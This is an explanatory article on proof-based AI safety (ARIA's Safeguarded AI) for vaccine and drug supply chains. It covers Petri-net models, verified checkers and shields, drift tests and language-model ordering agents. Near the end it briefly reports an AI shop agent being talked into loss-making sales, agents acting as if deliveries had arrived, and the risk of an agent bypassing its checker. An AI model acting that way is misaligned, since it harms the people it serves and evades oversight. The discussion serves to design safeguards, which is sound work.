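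The certificate records that proof. According to HASH's study for ARIA, it certifies the probability that the system will meet its safety criteria across many historical, imagined or computer-generated scenarios. Nobody has to know the right decision for each scenario in advance. People do have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification includes everything patients need, because the certificate covers neither.

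### A vaccine shipment as a Petri net

The ARIA programme builds many of its world models as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which represent locations or conditions and hold tokens, and transitions, which represent events. When a transition fires, it removes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. The positions of all the tokens make up the state of the system.

For a vaccine shipment, each batch can be a token that carries three pieces of data: its temperature, its remaining shelf life and a status of "clear", "unassessed" or "failed". Other tokens represent free slots in a cold store along the route. A simple version has six transitions:

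| Transition | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A batch in transit and a free slot | Moves the batch to the cold store and fills the slot |
| Resume | A batch in the cold store | Puts the batch back in transit and frees the slot |
| Breach | A clear batch outside 2–8°C, in transit or in the cold store | Changes its status to "unassessed" |
| Quarantine | An unassessed batch | Moves it to quarantine, freeing any slot it held |
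| Assess | A batch in quarantine and an assessor's verdict | Marks it "clear" and returns it to transit, or marks it "failed" and destroys it |
| Deliver | A clear batch in transit with at least 180 days of shelf life | Moves it to the clinic |

Temperature and shelf life keep changing while a token stays in one place. Suppose the coolant has run out and the air outside is at 25°C. The temperature *T* of the container might then follow

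d*T*/d*t* = (25 − *T*)/40,

with time in hours. A container that starts at 5°C reaches 8°C after 6.5 hours. Shelf life might fall by one day per day in the cold and by ten days per day above 8°C. The modeller can add random noise to these equations, for example to represent changeable weather, and can draw each journey time from a probability distribution.

Nets with all these features are called stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, where "coloured" means that the tokens carry data. The ARIA SgAI Notebook, a series of posts by the programme's researchers, traces these nets to Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. In the early 2000s, Everdij and Blom wanted to calculate the probability of a mid-air collision, which is too rare to measure by testing.

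Even a plain net, without data or timing, can reveal serious design errors. The Notebook models an industrial gas supplier that refills a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen whenever the customer's production line has used 8 units since the last order. Some nitrogen also boils off, which the rule doesn't count. If enough boils off, the tank is empty before the line has used 8 units, so the supplier never sends a refill and the line stops permanently. A pharmacy that reorders after every 20 vials dispensed could get stuck in the same way if staff throw out expired vials without counting them.

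Adding time to the model shows whether a shared resource can arrive soon enough. In another version of the model, one tanker serves two sites. The busier site reorders when it has 16 units left, which last about 17 hours. If the tanker has just left for the other site, it needs about 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the busier site. That is 19 hours, so the busier site could run out about 2 hours before the tanker arrives. Lubat, Hladik and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling and Analysis of Supply Chains using Product Time Petri Nets*, use a different kind of net to study whether a chain of factories and assembly sites can meet its time limits. They model each part separately and then combine the models.

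For a plain net with finitely many states, a program can list every state the system can reach, then prove that a forbidden state never occurs, that a store never holds more than a certain amount, or that the system never gets stuck. This method does not work directly for the full vaccine model, because a temperature can take infinitely many values. The Notebook's September 2026 post describes formal guarantees for such models as an open research problem. Some properties of the shipment are still easy to prove because they don't depend on the exact temperature.

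### Two rules for the shipment

HASH's list of safety requirements includes never delivering a batch that has failed or still needs an assessment. In the model, this means:

*In every reachable state, every batch at the clinic has the status "clear".*

The clinic starts with no batches. Only the Deliver transition can add one, and it accepts only clear batches. No transition changes a batch's status after delivery. The rule therefore holds after any number of steps, regardless of the weather or the AI's decisions. The proof works for an AI of any size and doesn't require analysing it.

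However, this proof covers only the recorded status, not the true temperature. If a sensor takes a reading every 15 minutes, a batch could pass 8°C just after a reading and arrive at the clinic before the next one. To rule this out, the proof has to use the warming equation. With the air at 25°C or below, a container at 7.8°C warms by at most 0.11°C in 15 minutes. If the system treats any reading above 7.8°C as a breach, the true temperature cannot pass 8°C unnoticed. This holds only if the sensor is accurate and the container warms no faster than the equation predicts.

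Another of HASH's requirements is that the system never recommends an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. This is harder to write down, because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. One precise version is

*R*(*s*, *a*, θ) ≤ *R*(*s*, continue, θ)

for every reachable state *s*, every intervention *a* that the controller may choose there, and every θ in a stated range. *R* is the probability that the batch leaves 2–8°C before delivery if the controller takes the action now and does not intervene again. The symbol θ stands for conditions that the planner doesn't know exactly, such as the outside temperature. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, likewise suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

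Both sides of the inequality must use the same θ. Suppose continuing has a 10% risk of a breach on a mild day and 20% on a hot day, while diverting to a cold store has a 4% risk on a mild day and 12% on a hot day. Diverting is safer in either case. But a verifier that compared the worst figure for diverting, 12%, with the best figure for continuing, 10%, would forbid diverting.

A controller can satisfy both rules by leaving every batch in the cold store until it expires. The specification therefore also needs a delivery target, such as a 95% probability that a batch arrives within 48 hours. The rule about interventions may still be too strict, because it would forbid a faster route with a slightly higher risk of a breach even if the clinic had run out of vaccine.

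### Joining a network proof to a system proof

The rule about failed batches can be proved without knowing anything about the AI, because the Deliver transition blocks every delivery that would break it. When safety depends on the AI's own choices, a proof has to combine what is known about the neural network and the system around it. Tools that analyse the two together usually cover only a limited period, because their approximation errors grow with each step.

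Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the problem into two proofs:

ψ(*N*), and for every function *f*: if ψ(*f*), then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*))).

Here *N* is the neural network, *S* the ordinary software around it, *W* the world model and Φ the safety requirement for the whole system. A network verifier proves that *N* satisfies ψ, a condition on the network alone. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, confirms that any controller satisfying ψ keeps the whole system safe. Developers who retrain the network have to repeat only the network proof.

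In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply the method to antibiotic dosing. Vancomycin treats severe infections, but too much can damage the kidneys. Their network receives the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose every 12 hours. The system requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts.

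The world model treats the body as a single container. The gut absorbs each dose *D* at rate *k*ₐ, and the body clears the drug at rate *k*ₑ. If *V* is the volume over which the drug spreads, one dose produces the concentration

*C*(*D*, *t*) = *D* × *k*ₐ/(*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) × (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*)).

The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ) and then falls. If *k*ₐ is 1 per hour, *k*ₑ is 0.1 per hour and *V* is 50 litres, a dose of 1,000 mg peaks after about 2.6 hours at 15.5 mg per litre. Doubling the dose doubles the peak but does not change when it occurs.

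The property ψ is that for every concentration *c* up to the limit, *c* plus the peak of the chosen dose is at most the limit. If the limit is 30 mg per litre and the blood contains 14, a dose of 1,000 mg is allowed because 14 + 15.5 = 29.5. Since the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose, ψ is a linear condition that a network verifier can handle. The researchers checked it with Marabou, using the specification language Vehicle. The exponentials and the passage of time appear only in the other half of the argument, which they proved in the proof assistant Rocq:

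1. When the network chooses a dose, the concentration is at or below the limit.
2. By ψ, the new dose cannot take it above the limit, even if none of the old drug clears in the meantime.
3. By the time of the next dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the concentration is still at or below the limit and the argument starts again at step 1.

In the example, the concentration falls to about 11 mg per litre after 12 hours. The argument can be repeated indefinitely, so it covers unlimited time. It requires only that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak.

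### Gaps in the dosing proof

For the network half of the proof, Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or in the translation between the tools could make the combined theorem false. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to replace the axiom with a proof that Rocq can check.

The network also always outputs a dose slightly above zero, but a patient exactly at the limit must receive nothing. The researchers therefore proved that in the top 1% of the allowed range, the dose is smaller than a tiny amount that counts as zero. A real pump would need software that rounds such a dose down to zero.

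A gap in the definitions is easier to miss. The theorem limits the "total concentration", but the formula for this total counts only the doses the controller has given, not any drug already in the blood at the start. Suppose the patient starts with 14 mg per litre and receives 1,000 mg. Twelve hours later the formula gives 6.7 mg per litre, while the true figure is 10.9. A controller using the formula could then choose a dose that takes the true concentration to about 32, above the limit of 30. Measuring the patient's blood before each dose would avoid the problem, and adding a term for the starting drug would repair the theorem. A proof assistant cannot detect an omission like this, because the theorem is true as written.

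The world model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but for severe vancomycin-sensitive infections doctors give it through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The safety proof also depends on the model's assumption that *k*ₑ stays constant, but vancomycin can damage the kidneys, which can reduce *k*ₑ. If *k*ₑ fell from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour, the permitted dose of 1,000 mg would take the concentration to about 31.5 mg per litre.

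Finally, a network that never gave any drug would satisfy the theorem. Sirman and colleagues built their network to show that the two kinds of proof can work together, and they did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

### The same proof for random demand

For a pharmacy, the corresponding danger is too little stock. The body clears vancomycin, which moves the concentration away from the toxic limit, but patients' demand moves the stock towards zero. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on demand as well as a condition on the orders.

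Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier examples has overnight delivery, demand never exceeds 70 vials a week, and the store can hold 90. The network proof could show that for every stock count from 0 to 90, the network's order brings the stock to between 70 and 90. Each week then starts with enough vials for any allowed demand and ends with between 0 and 90, the range the proof covers. The same argument applies the next week, so the pharmacy never runs short, provided every delivery arrives in full.

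This argument fails if demand follows a bell curve, which has no maximum. With an average of 40 vials and a standard deviation of 10, any stock level has some chance of being too low each week, and a stock-out is eventually certain. The requirement has to change from never running out to a limit on the probability of running out over a stated period.

For a limit of 1% a year, the weekly risk must be at most 1%/52, or about 0.019%. An order-up-to level of 76 vials gives a weekly risk of about 0.016%. The network verifier now has to prove, still without using probabilities, that every order brings the stock to between 76 and 90 vials. The proof assistant handles the randomness by adding up the 52 weekly risks to get a yearly risk of about 0.8%.

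Adding the weekly risks is valid even if the weeks are not independent. But each week's risk must stay below 0.019% whatever happened in earlier weeks, and during an outbreak, one busy week makes another more likely. The world model therefore needs a separate outbreak state with higher demand, and the network must receive enough information to order more in that state.

Random delivery times complicate the proof further, because no order can guarantee the stock level at the start of the next week. One option is a supermartingale certificate, the danger score described earlier that must not rise on average. Ammann lists these certificates among those the ARIA programme's tools should support. The property to prove about the network would then be that each order keeps the average score from rising, which may be harder to express as a linear condition.

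### What HASH learned from the industry

In April 2025, HASH and the University of Oxford began a project to apply these methods to chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists David Parker, a co-creator of the model checker PRISM, and Adrián Puerto Aubel, a specialist in Petri nets, among the researchers. Over the year, HASH held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies.

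The resulting study describes six possible uses. Two concern short-term supply: preventing temperature breaches and responding when stock and demand no longer match. The others are monitoring suppliers, setting the parameters of production plans, transferring a recipe from the laboratory to the factory, and planning capacity 5 to 10 years ahead. HASH recognises that uncertainty grows so much over that period that capacity planning can offer only probability estimates that depend on the assumptions.

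Access to usable data was the most consistent obstacle. Some factory equipment stores its data only locally, and outside suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share theirs. Planners' unwritten knowledge was another major obstacle, particularly for allocating scarce stock and responding to disruptions. Companies may record what a planner did but seldom why, so a modeller cannot easily tell whether a planner ignored the software because they knew of an error in a forecast, expected tariffs to change or made a mistake.

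HASH has created realistic synthetic data so that work can begin without companies' confidential records. This data can be used to test whether the software works, but according to the study, validating a solution for a particular company still requires that company's real data.

Attitudes to AI varied widely, but many of the people HASH interviewed did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to approve or change the AI's decisions. Some repeated the AI's analysis by hand even when its error rate was low, because they could not see how it had reached its recommendation. A certificate might save them some of that work, but only if they trusted the world model behind it.

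HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. In May, Vilkinsons (2026) reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the company was working with firms to develop, test and deploy solutions ready for these methods. He said HASH wanted to extend its platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety. Neither his update nor the Notebook's September post reports a certificate from any pilot.

### The programme turns to cybersecurity

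ARIA had set aside £59 million for the whole Safeguarded AI programme. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work in the programme's applications area. A second phase was meant to fund AI for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or advises on physical processes such as power grids and supply chains.

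The programme first cancelled a different part, an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the effort was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof.

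In a later update, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced that the second phase of cyber-physical applications would not go ahead either. Existing projects, including HASH's, would continue to their planned end, and a few might receive extensions. ARIA gave two main reasons. First, the applications were meant to show that developers could release powerful AI only inside a verified system, instead of as a general chatbot, but companies had already made high-risk AI widely available. Second, ARIA considered the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had earlier said that software projects produce results sooner than physical ones.

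These reasons concern timing and strategy, and ARIA did not report that proofs about supply chains had failed. Ammann's plan still lists vaccine and drug supply chains among possible later applications. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its new funding is going elsewhere. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds verified cybersecurity products. Evidence about medicine supply will therefore have to come mostly from the existing projects and from companies that fund their own pilots.

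### Can a model be good enough?

The idea behind the programme is often called guaranteed safe AI, after a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Critics object that a proof is always about a model, and that nobody can describe the real world accurately enough for the proof to apply. They also point out that a correct model gives wrong answers if the data about the current situation are wrong.

The first objection matters more for some parts of the supply chain than for others. Companies write many of the rules themselves, such as which batches may leave quarantine or how many fit in a store, and software can enforce them, so models of these rules can be nearly exact. Engineers can also measure how quickly a container warms up. Outbreaks, factory closures and panic buying cause some of the worst shortages, but nobody can measure next year's in the same way. A proof that relies on their probabilities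 deserves much less trust than a proof that an unassessed batch cannot leave quarantine.

Proponents recommend conservative models, which assume conditions at least as bad as the real ones. If the air around the vaccine container might reach 35°C instead of 25°C, the container could pass 8°C after 4.2 hours instead of 6.5. A cautious system would stop a truck that is five hours from the clinic. This protects the vaccine, but it may leave the clinic without any. Similarly, holding extra stock to prevent shortages can lead to more waste. A conservative model works well for one requirement at a time, but someone still has to decide how to balance the requirements.

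The objection about specifications is strongest here. "No unassessed batch reaches a clinic" is precise, but HASH also wants its disruption system to avoid disproportionate harm to particular regions or groups of patients. Somebody has to decide how much harm is disproportionate before anyone can prove that the system avoids it. HASH's requirement that the system always detects temperature breaches has a different problem, which is that no proof about software can guarantee that a sensor works or that staff put it in the warmest part of the box.

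Supply chain data are often wrong. For example, stock counts may include expired vials, and sales records may omit unmet demand. Proponents would allow for errors up to a stated size, as in the 7.8°C limit, and monitor whether new observations still fit the model. This works for a slightly inaccurate thermometer but is much less useful for unrecorded demand, because the monitoring relies on the same records.

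The proponents' strongest answer may be to limit the claim to a narrow, well-defined part of the supply system. They could realistically attempt a proof for one approved route with one type of container, a known range of weather and a short list of permitted actions. A proof covering a country's entire medicine supply is unrealistic because that supply depends on the decisions of manufacturers, governments and competing buyers.

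Human planners also rely on models, and HASH found that many of these exist only in the planners' heads. The Notebook points out that a Petri net's probability distributions are explicit, so a reviewer can check its assumptions about delays. This makes a written model easier to criticise and correct than a planner's intuition, even when the model is no more accurate.

### When AI writes the proof

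In the past, proofs took too much work to be worthwhile for most systems. According to Ammann, the effort has usually grown steeply with the size of the system. AI can now do much of this work, because it can try many possible arguments while a small, trusted program called a kernel checks each step. An August 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook explains that it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI is, because the kernel rejects every invalid step. For the same reason, a hospital could accept a proof from a supplier's AI without trusting the supplier, as long as the hospital checked the proof with its own kernel and the proof was about the right system.

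The kernel only checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects that trust will mostly be needed in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help write these too, but no kernel can confirm that a specification expresses what a hospital wants.

The Notebook's September post contains an example of the kind of mistake to look for. It models the freshness of stored food with the equation d*x* = −*k*e^(−*T*/20) d*t*, and explains that food loses freshness faster at higher temperatures. But the equation makes freshness fall more slowly as temperature rises, so the rate at 25°C is only 37% of the rate at 5°C. If a vaccine model contained the same error, an AI could find a valid proof that a batch keeps longer in a warm truck than in a refrigerator.

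Reviewers can catch many such errors by asking the AI to prove simple facts that should obviously be true. For example, they could ask it to prove that a batch never has more shelf life left than an otherwise identical batch that has always been cooler. The proof would fail for the faulty equation and reveal the wrong sign. For the dosing model, they could ask it to prove that the total concentration at the start equals the amount already in the patient's blood. That proof would also fail, revealing the missing term.

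Reviewers can also test the specification by asking the AI for the worst policy that satisfies it. For the vaccine shipment, the AI might return the controller that leaves every batch in the cold store, which would show the reviewers that they need to add a delivery target. Even a pharmacist who cannot read a proof in Rocq would immediately recognise that this policy is unacceptable.

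## Checks and fallbacks during operation

A hospital can use an ordering AI that nobody has verified if a much simpler program checks every order before it goes out. For the pharmacy, this would work as follows:

1. The AI reads the stock count and proposes an order.
2. A small checker, which the developers have verified, tests the proposal against hard limits.
3. If the proposal passes, the checker sends it to the wholesaler.
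4. If the proposal fails or doesn't arrive in time, a simple verified fallback rule places the order instead.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an example from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16 and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system works the same way whether a person, a neural network or anything else is flying the aircraft.

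By verifying only the checker and the fallback, developers can guarantee that the whole system stays within its safety limits whatever the AI proposes, provided the world model is right. Retraining the AI therefore doesn't require a new proof. The fallback can also be much cruder than the AI. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to keep the system safe, so a pharmacy's fallback could waste some vials. But both verified parts have to run every time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee fails if a software fault crashes either of them.

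Shielding is a closely related method from reinforcement learning. A shield either gives the AI a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action the AI has chosen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds, so the shield can't wait until the tank is nearly empty. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, and it never lets the AI open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

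### Why stopping is not safe

If the checker rejects an order and nothing replaces it, a pharmacy can run short, because patients keep using the stock and a new order takes time to arrive. A pharmacy is more like an aircraft than a self-driving car. The car can usually fall back on braking, because it stays safe once parked in a safe place. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as its fallback.

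The fallback can therefore prevent a stock-out only if it takes over early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable region as a set of acceptable states from which the fallback can keep the system in that set forever. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is already outside the region, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

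Suppose the pharmacy's deliveries now take a week, so an order placed on Sunday night arrives the following Sunday night, just before the next count. The wards use at most 70 vials a week, and the wholesaler can deliver up to 70. If a count finds fewer than 70 vials, the pharmacy could run out before any new order arrives. If it finds 70 or more, the fallback can order enough to bring the total on the shelf and on order to at least 140. The wards then use at most 70, so at least 70 are on the shelf at the next count, and the same argument applies again. The recoverable region is therefore every count of 70 vials or more.

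The checker requires the vials on the shelf and the order to add up to at least 140. For example, suppose there are 90 vials on the shelf and the AI orders 30. The shelf stock would cover a week with demand of 70, but only 50 vials would be there at the next count, and another busy week would cause a stock-out that nobody could prevent. The checker has to reject the order now and replace it with an order for 50, because waiting until the count fell below 70 would be a week too late.

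A limit on deliveries makes the region smaller. Suppose the wholesaler supplies at most 45 vials a week and demand can stay at 70 for three weeks. Stock falls by 25 vials in each of the first two weeks and must still be at least 70 when the third begins, so the pharmacy needs 120 vials at the start. If demand could stay at 70 indefinitely, no amount of stock would be enough. *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011) derives the exact condition under which a network of stores can keep its stock within fixed ranges despite any demand up to a stated limit.

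The pharmacy can also agree a standing order with the wholesaler, which makes it safer to do nothing. If 70 vials arrive every week unless the checker sends a different order, the pharmacy stays in the recoverable region even when its computers are down. Stock would grow by about 30 vials a week on average, so this works only until the store fills up or vials start to expire.

The worst-case rule leaves the AI little to decide. If storage and expiry limit the stock on the shelf plus the order to 160 vials, the AI can only choose a total between 140 and 160. It has more freedom if the checker uses a demand limit that changes with the forecast. For example, a limit of 58 vials for each of two summer weeks lowers the required total to 116. But the safety of the order then depends on the forecast's limit being correct.

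### When the limit is a probability

If demand follows a bell curve, some risk of a stock-out always remains. The fallback can't reduce the coming week's risk, because its order arrives too late. The recoverable region must therefore consist of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe with high probability, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

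One common type of probabilistic shield blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest possible risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields don't guarantee any limit on overall risk. For example, if the safest order carries a weekly risk of 0.01% and the shield allows ten times that, it can approve every order while the risk over a year reaches about 5%.

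They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on probability without sometimes interfering with an AI that already meets it. Suppose a port closure and a factory fire each happen in 1% of years, never in the same year, and the hospital accepts a 1% yearly risk of a stock-out. An AI that always runs out of stock after a closure but never after a fire meets the limit, while one that always runs out after either event has a 2% risk and exceeds it. During a closure the two behave identically, and the shield has no information about what each would have done after a fire, so it has to block both or neither.

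Heck and colleagues' cautious shields use worst-case assumptions about the events that didn't happen. In their experiments, these shields blocked the same actions as shields that allow no avoidable risk. A third type uses logs of past decisions to learn which other actions it can safely allow. It keeps the guarantee and blocks fewer actions, but may need very large logs.

### Detecting a broken guarantee

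The checker's limit on demand may stop being valid. One week with demand of 71 disproves a worst-case limit of 70. A 99% limit is harder to test, because demand should occasionally exceed it even when the limit is valid.

Banks have a similar problem with their estimates of possible losses. Under rules from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank counts how often losses exceed a 99% bound in 250 observations, and up to four exceedances put it in the green zone. An accurate model has five or more about 11% of the time. Banks collect 250 daily observations in a year of trading, but 250 weekly orders take nearly five years. SAMA, the Saudi central bank, says in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* that banks should use the binomial distribution to work out the zones for other sample sizes. Over 52 weeks, three or more exceedances would occur by chance in only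 1.5% of years, so three is a reasonable trigger for an alarm. But if the true rate had risen from 1% to 5%, a yearly review would still miss the change about half the time.

A sequential test can raise the alarm in any week. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 5 after each week in which demand exceeds the limit, and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after every other week. If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is

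0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the test runs. Two exceedances in the first 7 weeks are enough to trigger it, as are three in the first 47.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower limit on the average delay of any such test. If *p* is the promised rate of exceedances, *r* the true rate and α the permitted chance of a false alarm, the average delay is at least

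ln(1/α) / [*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))].

With a promised rate of 1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, this gives:

| True rate of exceedances | Minimum average delay for weekly orders | Average number of exceedances by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 765 weeks | 15 |
| 5% | 73 weeks | 3.6 |
| 10% | 21 weeks | 2.1 |
| 18% | 8 weeks | 1.5 |

The last row is the earlier example in which average demand rises from 40 to 55 vials. If the failure rate only doubles, no test can be expected to detect the increase in less than about 15 years.

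These figures assume that the problem exists when the test starts. If it begins later, the score has usually fallen in the meantime. After four years at the promised rate, a typical score is about 0.006, and the average delay at a true rate of 5% rises from at least 73 weeks to nearly 200. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured a similar effect in a more advanced test, whose median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. Restarting the score at 1 whenever it falls below 1 avoids this extra delay, but makes an eventual false alarm certain.

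Tests that use the size of demand detect a shift faster than tests that only count exceedances. If average demand rises from 40 to 47 vials, the exceedance rate rises to about 5%. A test that assumes demand follows a bell curve could detect this in as little as 12 weeks on average, compared with about 70 weeks for a test that counts exceedances. Conformal martingales don't need the bell curve assumption. They update a similar score using the rank of each new forecast error among past ones, and the score grows if the errors stop looking exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends them for checking whether a calibrated model's assumptions still hold.

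Even 12 weeks is a long time for a life-saving drug. An adaptive conformal margin would start to grow after the first miss, but the pharmacist also needs to act on outside news, such as a competing drug going into shortage, before the statistics show a change.

### Language models that place orders

Language-model agents especially need an outside check because they can respond differently to the same situation. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had them play the Beer Game, an exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next level up. With the best setup, costs were 80% lower than those of student teams. But two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

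Results also varied between runs with identical customer demand. The small model Qwen-3 4B averaged a cost of 1,585 over 30 runs, but its worst run cost 2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, and its worst run cost 8,644. Even when customers bought exactly four units every week, orders differed from run to run, and the differences were larger further up the supply chain. Using the most common of 100 answers didn't help, so the researchers attribute the instability to a poor ordering strategy rather than random noise. These models are small or dated, and newer ones may be steadier.

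When Long and colleagues capped each agent's spending at twice total customer demand, Qwen's average cost fell by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. Training the model on simulated supply chains reduced the average further, to 952, and the worst to 1,353. Unlike the cap, however, training doesn't guarantee a limit on any future order.

A spending cap only prevents orders that are too large, but a hospital also has to prevent orders that are too small. Language models can be poor at judging how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), the best order in one high-margin scenario was 225 units, but GPT-4 ordered 182 on average, close to the human benchmark of 177. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Gemini 3 Flash had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missing unit cost as much as a spare one, and in only 76% when it cost 19 times as much. With a conventional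 formula, the share rose from 47% to 60%. An instruction to avoid shortages may have little effect, so the checker should enforce the minimum order.

The agent should return its order in fixed fields, such as product code, quantity, supplier and delivery date, so ordinary software can check each one. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket system whose agent writes structured purchase orders for a supervisor to approve. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, checks that orders fall within each supplier's minimum and maximum quantities, arrive in time, and are enough, with existing stock, to cover total demand.

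For the pharmacy, the checker would accept only approved products and suppliers, and quantities that keep the total between 140 and 160 vials. It has to add up all open orders, because ten orders of 20 vials could each pass alone but together exceed the limit. It should also read the stock count directly from the inventory system, since agents sometimes act as if a delivery has arrived when it has not. Only the checker should have the password for the wholesaler's ordering system, because otherwise the agent could bypass the checker.

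Some errors would still get through. If the pharmacy stocks two strengths of a drug and the agent confuses them, both orders can be within their limits while patients get too little of the strength they need. If the agent chooses the more expensive of two approved suppliers, the checker also can't determine whether it did so for a good reason or because of a sales email.

Users can talk an AI agent into bad decisions. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a huge loss, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. In the second phase, Anthropic added better tools and a second AI agent as manager. The shop became profitable with newer models, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate it. An AI manager may also be open to persuasion,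 but a minimum price enforced by ordinary code would have blocked the loss-making sales whatever customers said.

### Does human approval help?

Hospitals can require a pharmacist to approve every AI order, but this safeguard is weak if pharmacists approve nearly everything. People tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the study shows how people respond to bad advice but not how often a real system gives it.

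Evidence from medication alerts points to the opposite problem, in which people ignore correct warnings. Clinicians override a median of 87% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. Many of these overrides are probably right, since 92% of alerts at one medical centre were clinically insignificant. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that matter.

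The design of an alert greatly affects how well it works. At a hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Alerts aimed at a small group of patients can also work well. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers, with acceptance ranging from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology.

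No comparable figures are available for hospital stock orders, but the workload suggests a similar risk. A pharmacist who spends 30 seconds approving each of 2,000 product lines a week needs nearly 17 hours, and almost every order will be fine. If the checker refers only 40 unusual orders, the pharmacist can spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours. The checker should block orders that break a hard limit rather than show a warning that a tired pharmacist can dismiss.

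High agreement with an AI doesn't show whether people are checking it carefully. In Sierra Leone, planners' close agreement with the system could reflect good proposals, automation bias or both. People can also distrust an AI too much, as when planners repeated an AI's analysis by hand despite its low error rate.

The best argument for human approval is that people know things the model doesn't. A pharmacist may have heard that a new ward is opening or that a driver is on strike. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* supports this with an experiment in which 69 participants managed stock for a fashion retailer's products. Scores were measured as a share of the maximum possible profit. The AI scored 0.482 alone and 0.534 when a person saw its reasoning and made the final decision. People could step in when the model failed to notice that a delivery had been lost. When they could only give the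 AI general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so occasional supervision brought no visible benefit.

Each participant managed one product at a time, so they could give each decision far more attention than someone approving 2,000 lines. Evidence from working businesses is mixed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a field experiment in which an algorithm held less stock than human buyers and still had fewer stock-outs. A study of four supply-chain companies, cited in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that small human adjustments to forecasts tended to make them worse, while large ones tended to improve them. This makes sense if people make large changes when they know something specific and small ones out of habit.

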